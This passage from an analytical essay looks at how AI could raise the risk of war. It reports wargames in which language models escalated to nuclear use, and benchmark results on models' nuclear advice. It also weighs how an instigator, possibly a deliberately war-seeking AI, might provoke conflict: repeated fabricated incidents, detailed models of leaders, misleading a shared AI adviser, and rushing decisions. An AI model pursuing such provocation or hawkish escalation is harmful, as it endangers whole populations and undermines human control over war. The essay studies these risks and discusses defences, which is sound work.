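These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is probably wrong if they all involve the same two states. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two states are close enough to war for each attempt to have a 10% chance of success. Otherwise, no attempt can succeed. The first attempt still has a 2% chance of success, but even 35 attempts without exposure would have less than a 20% chance of starting a war, and further attempts would add almost nothing. Spreading the attempts over many pairs of states would avoid this limit, but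 only for an instigator that did not mind which pair went to war.

A failed attempt can also change the odds of the next one. If each failure made governments more sceptical and cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth, an endless series of attempts would have only an 18% chance of ever succeeding, even without exposure. If each failure added to the anger, as may have happened in Korea and Kashmir, and raised the next attempt's chance by a tenth, 16 attempts would be enough for an even chance of success.

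### AI models in simulated crises

If governments take advice from AI, an instigator would have to predict machines as well as people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

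The models' predictions were often fairly good in games without a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war counts as 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The predictions could be badly wrong when a deadline was near. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline against the other models but won 75% of its games with one, because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the 19th, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

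Gemini had a long record of its opponent's behaviour, but only from turns in which restraint did not yet mean defeat. An instigator would face the same difficulty with human leaders, since it would need to know how they behave in a kind of crisis that most of them have never been in.

Payne also programmed accidents, in which the software replaced a move with a more aggressive one and told only the player who had made it. This happened in 86% of the games, and opponents could not distinguish the accidents from deliberate acts. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament occurred because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's choice to the top of the scale.

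The rules of the game may explain some of the aggression. In each turn, the player who escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so players had little reason to concede. Neither player had to persuade a cabinet or answer to voters. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports much less nuclear use. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked eight models for a recommendation five times for each version, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use less than 2% of the time.

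GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In Payne's tournament, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance per turn would have led to nuclear use in only about 28% of games that long. The same model can evidently behave very differently when the rules change, so a government's AI adviser might not behave as it did in any test.

When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Jensen and colleagues also found that nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. An instigator with a copy of a government's model could run it thousands of times and learn how often it recommends force,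 but still would not know what it would recommend on a particular occasion.

An earlier experiment suggests that the factors that sway a model are easier to predict than how warlike it is. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to invade in five imaginary cases, from 0 to 100. Strong domestic support raised the score by 26 points and good odds of victory by 23, about twice the effect of casualties or economic losses. A closing window of opportunity made little difference. Most of the other models Chupilkin tried, all now old, responded to the same two factors, but their average scores ranged from 2 to 39.

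Simulations like these cannot show what officials would do with a model's advice, or how a rival government would respond. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their multiple-choice format also left out private messages and requests for more information, which governments have often used to keep an incident from escalating.

### Six ways AI might lead to war

Four researchers at RAND, led by Zachary Burdette, consider the wider effects of AI in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. They examine six hypotheses:

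- AI shifts the balance of power and tempts the stronger state to attack.
- A state that expects to fall behind starts a preventive war.
- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks cheaper.
- Economic and social upheaval leads governments to pick a fight abroad.
- AI systems take military action that nobody intended, and this starts or worsens a crisis.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

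Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues confidently that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

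The historical record supports this answer best for unintended military action, since many accidents and mistaken attacks have not led governments to escalate. It offers less reassurance about what happens when war becomes cheaper to fight. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* models two major powers confronting each other over a third country and finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by making success more likely and lowering the economic costs. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI may encourage aggressors to hope for a quick and easy victory.

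In the bargaining example, AI's effect on the risk of war depends on whose costs it lowers. If AI halved the cost of war for both sides, A would still need to be 43% sure that B was soft before it gambled on a low offer. If AI cut only A's cost, from 0.1 to 0.02, that threshold would fall to 26%. Cheaper weapons on one side could therefore raise the risk of war even if nobody was trying to cause one.

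The reply on preventive war is weaker when a government cannot see how far a rival's AI programme has advanced. As for hawkish advice, the benchmark results suggest that current models would recommend a nuclear threat more often than a nuclear attack. Leaders would still have to decide whether to make the threat, and then whether to carry it out.

None of the six hypotheses involves an AI that deliberately tries to start a war, but such an AI would benefit if any of the changes they describe had already brought two states closer to fighting.

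### Would AI loosen the limits?

AI could make it practical to repeat attempts many times, but more attempts would also leave more evidence. If an instigator made 20 at once, each with an independent 5% chance of being traced, investigators would have a 64% chance of tracing at least one. If the attempts shared a method, tracing one could lead investigators to the rest.

Detailed models of individual leaders might help more, since provocation benefits the sender in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an extremist only if the sender knows the leader well. An AI could draw on everything a leader has said and written. Yet most leaders have decided whether to go to war only once or twice, if at all, and they seldom decide alone. In 1969, for example, a model of Nixon alone might have wrongly predicted an air strike on North Korea, which two members of his cabinet opposed.

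If several governments relied on the same AI adviser, a single false report could mislead them all. Allies' decisions would no longer be independent, so a local war could spread more easily. Governments could reduce this danger by using different models and having people check the reports the models rely on.

Governments can also use AI to check suspicious evidence against satellite images, sensor records and intercepted messages. A fabricated incident has to be consistent with all of these, including sources the instigator does not know about. Governments that expect fabrications will be slower to act on alarming news, which makes them harder to provoke but may lead them to doubt a genuine warning.

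Careful checking prevents a war only if it is finished before leaders commit themselves. If AI-driven weapons and faster decisions raised the chance of war per attempt from 2% to 4%, war would come before exposure in 43% of campaigns instead of 28%. So AI could help an instigator by rushing its targets' decisions, even if it didn't improve the instigator's predictions. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, under which rivals would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. This could help a government recognise a malfunction, or someone else's interference, while it could still delay its response.
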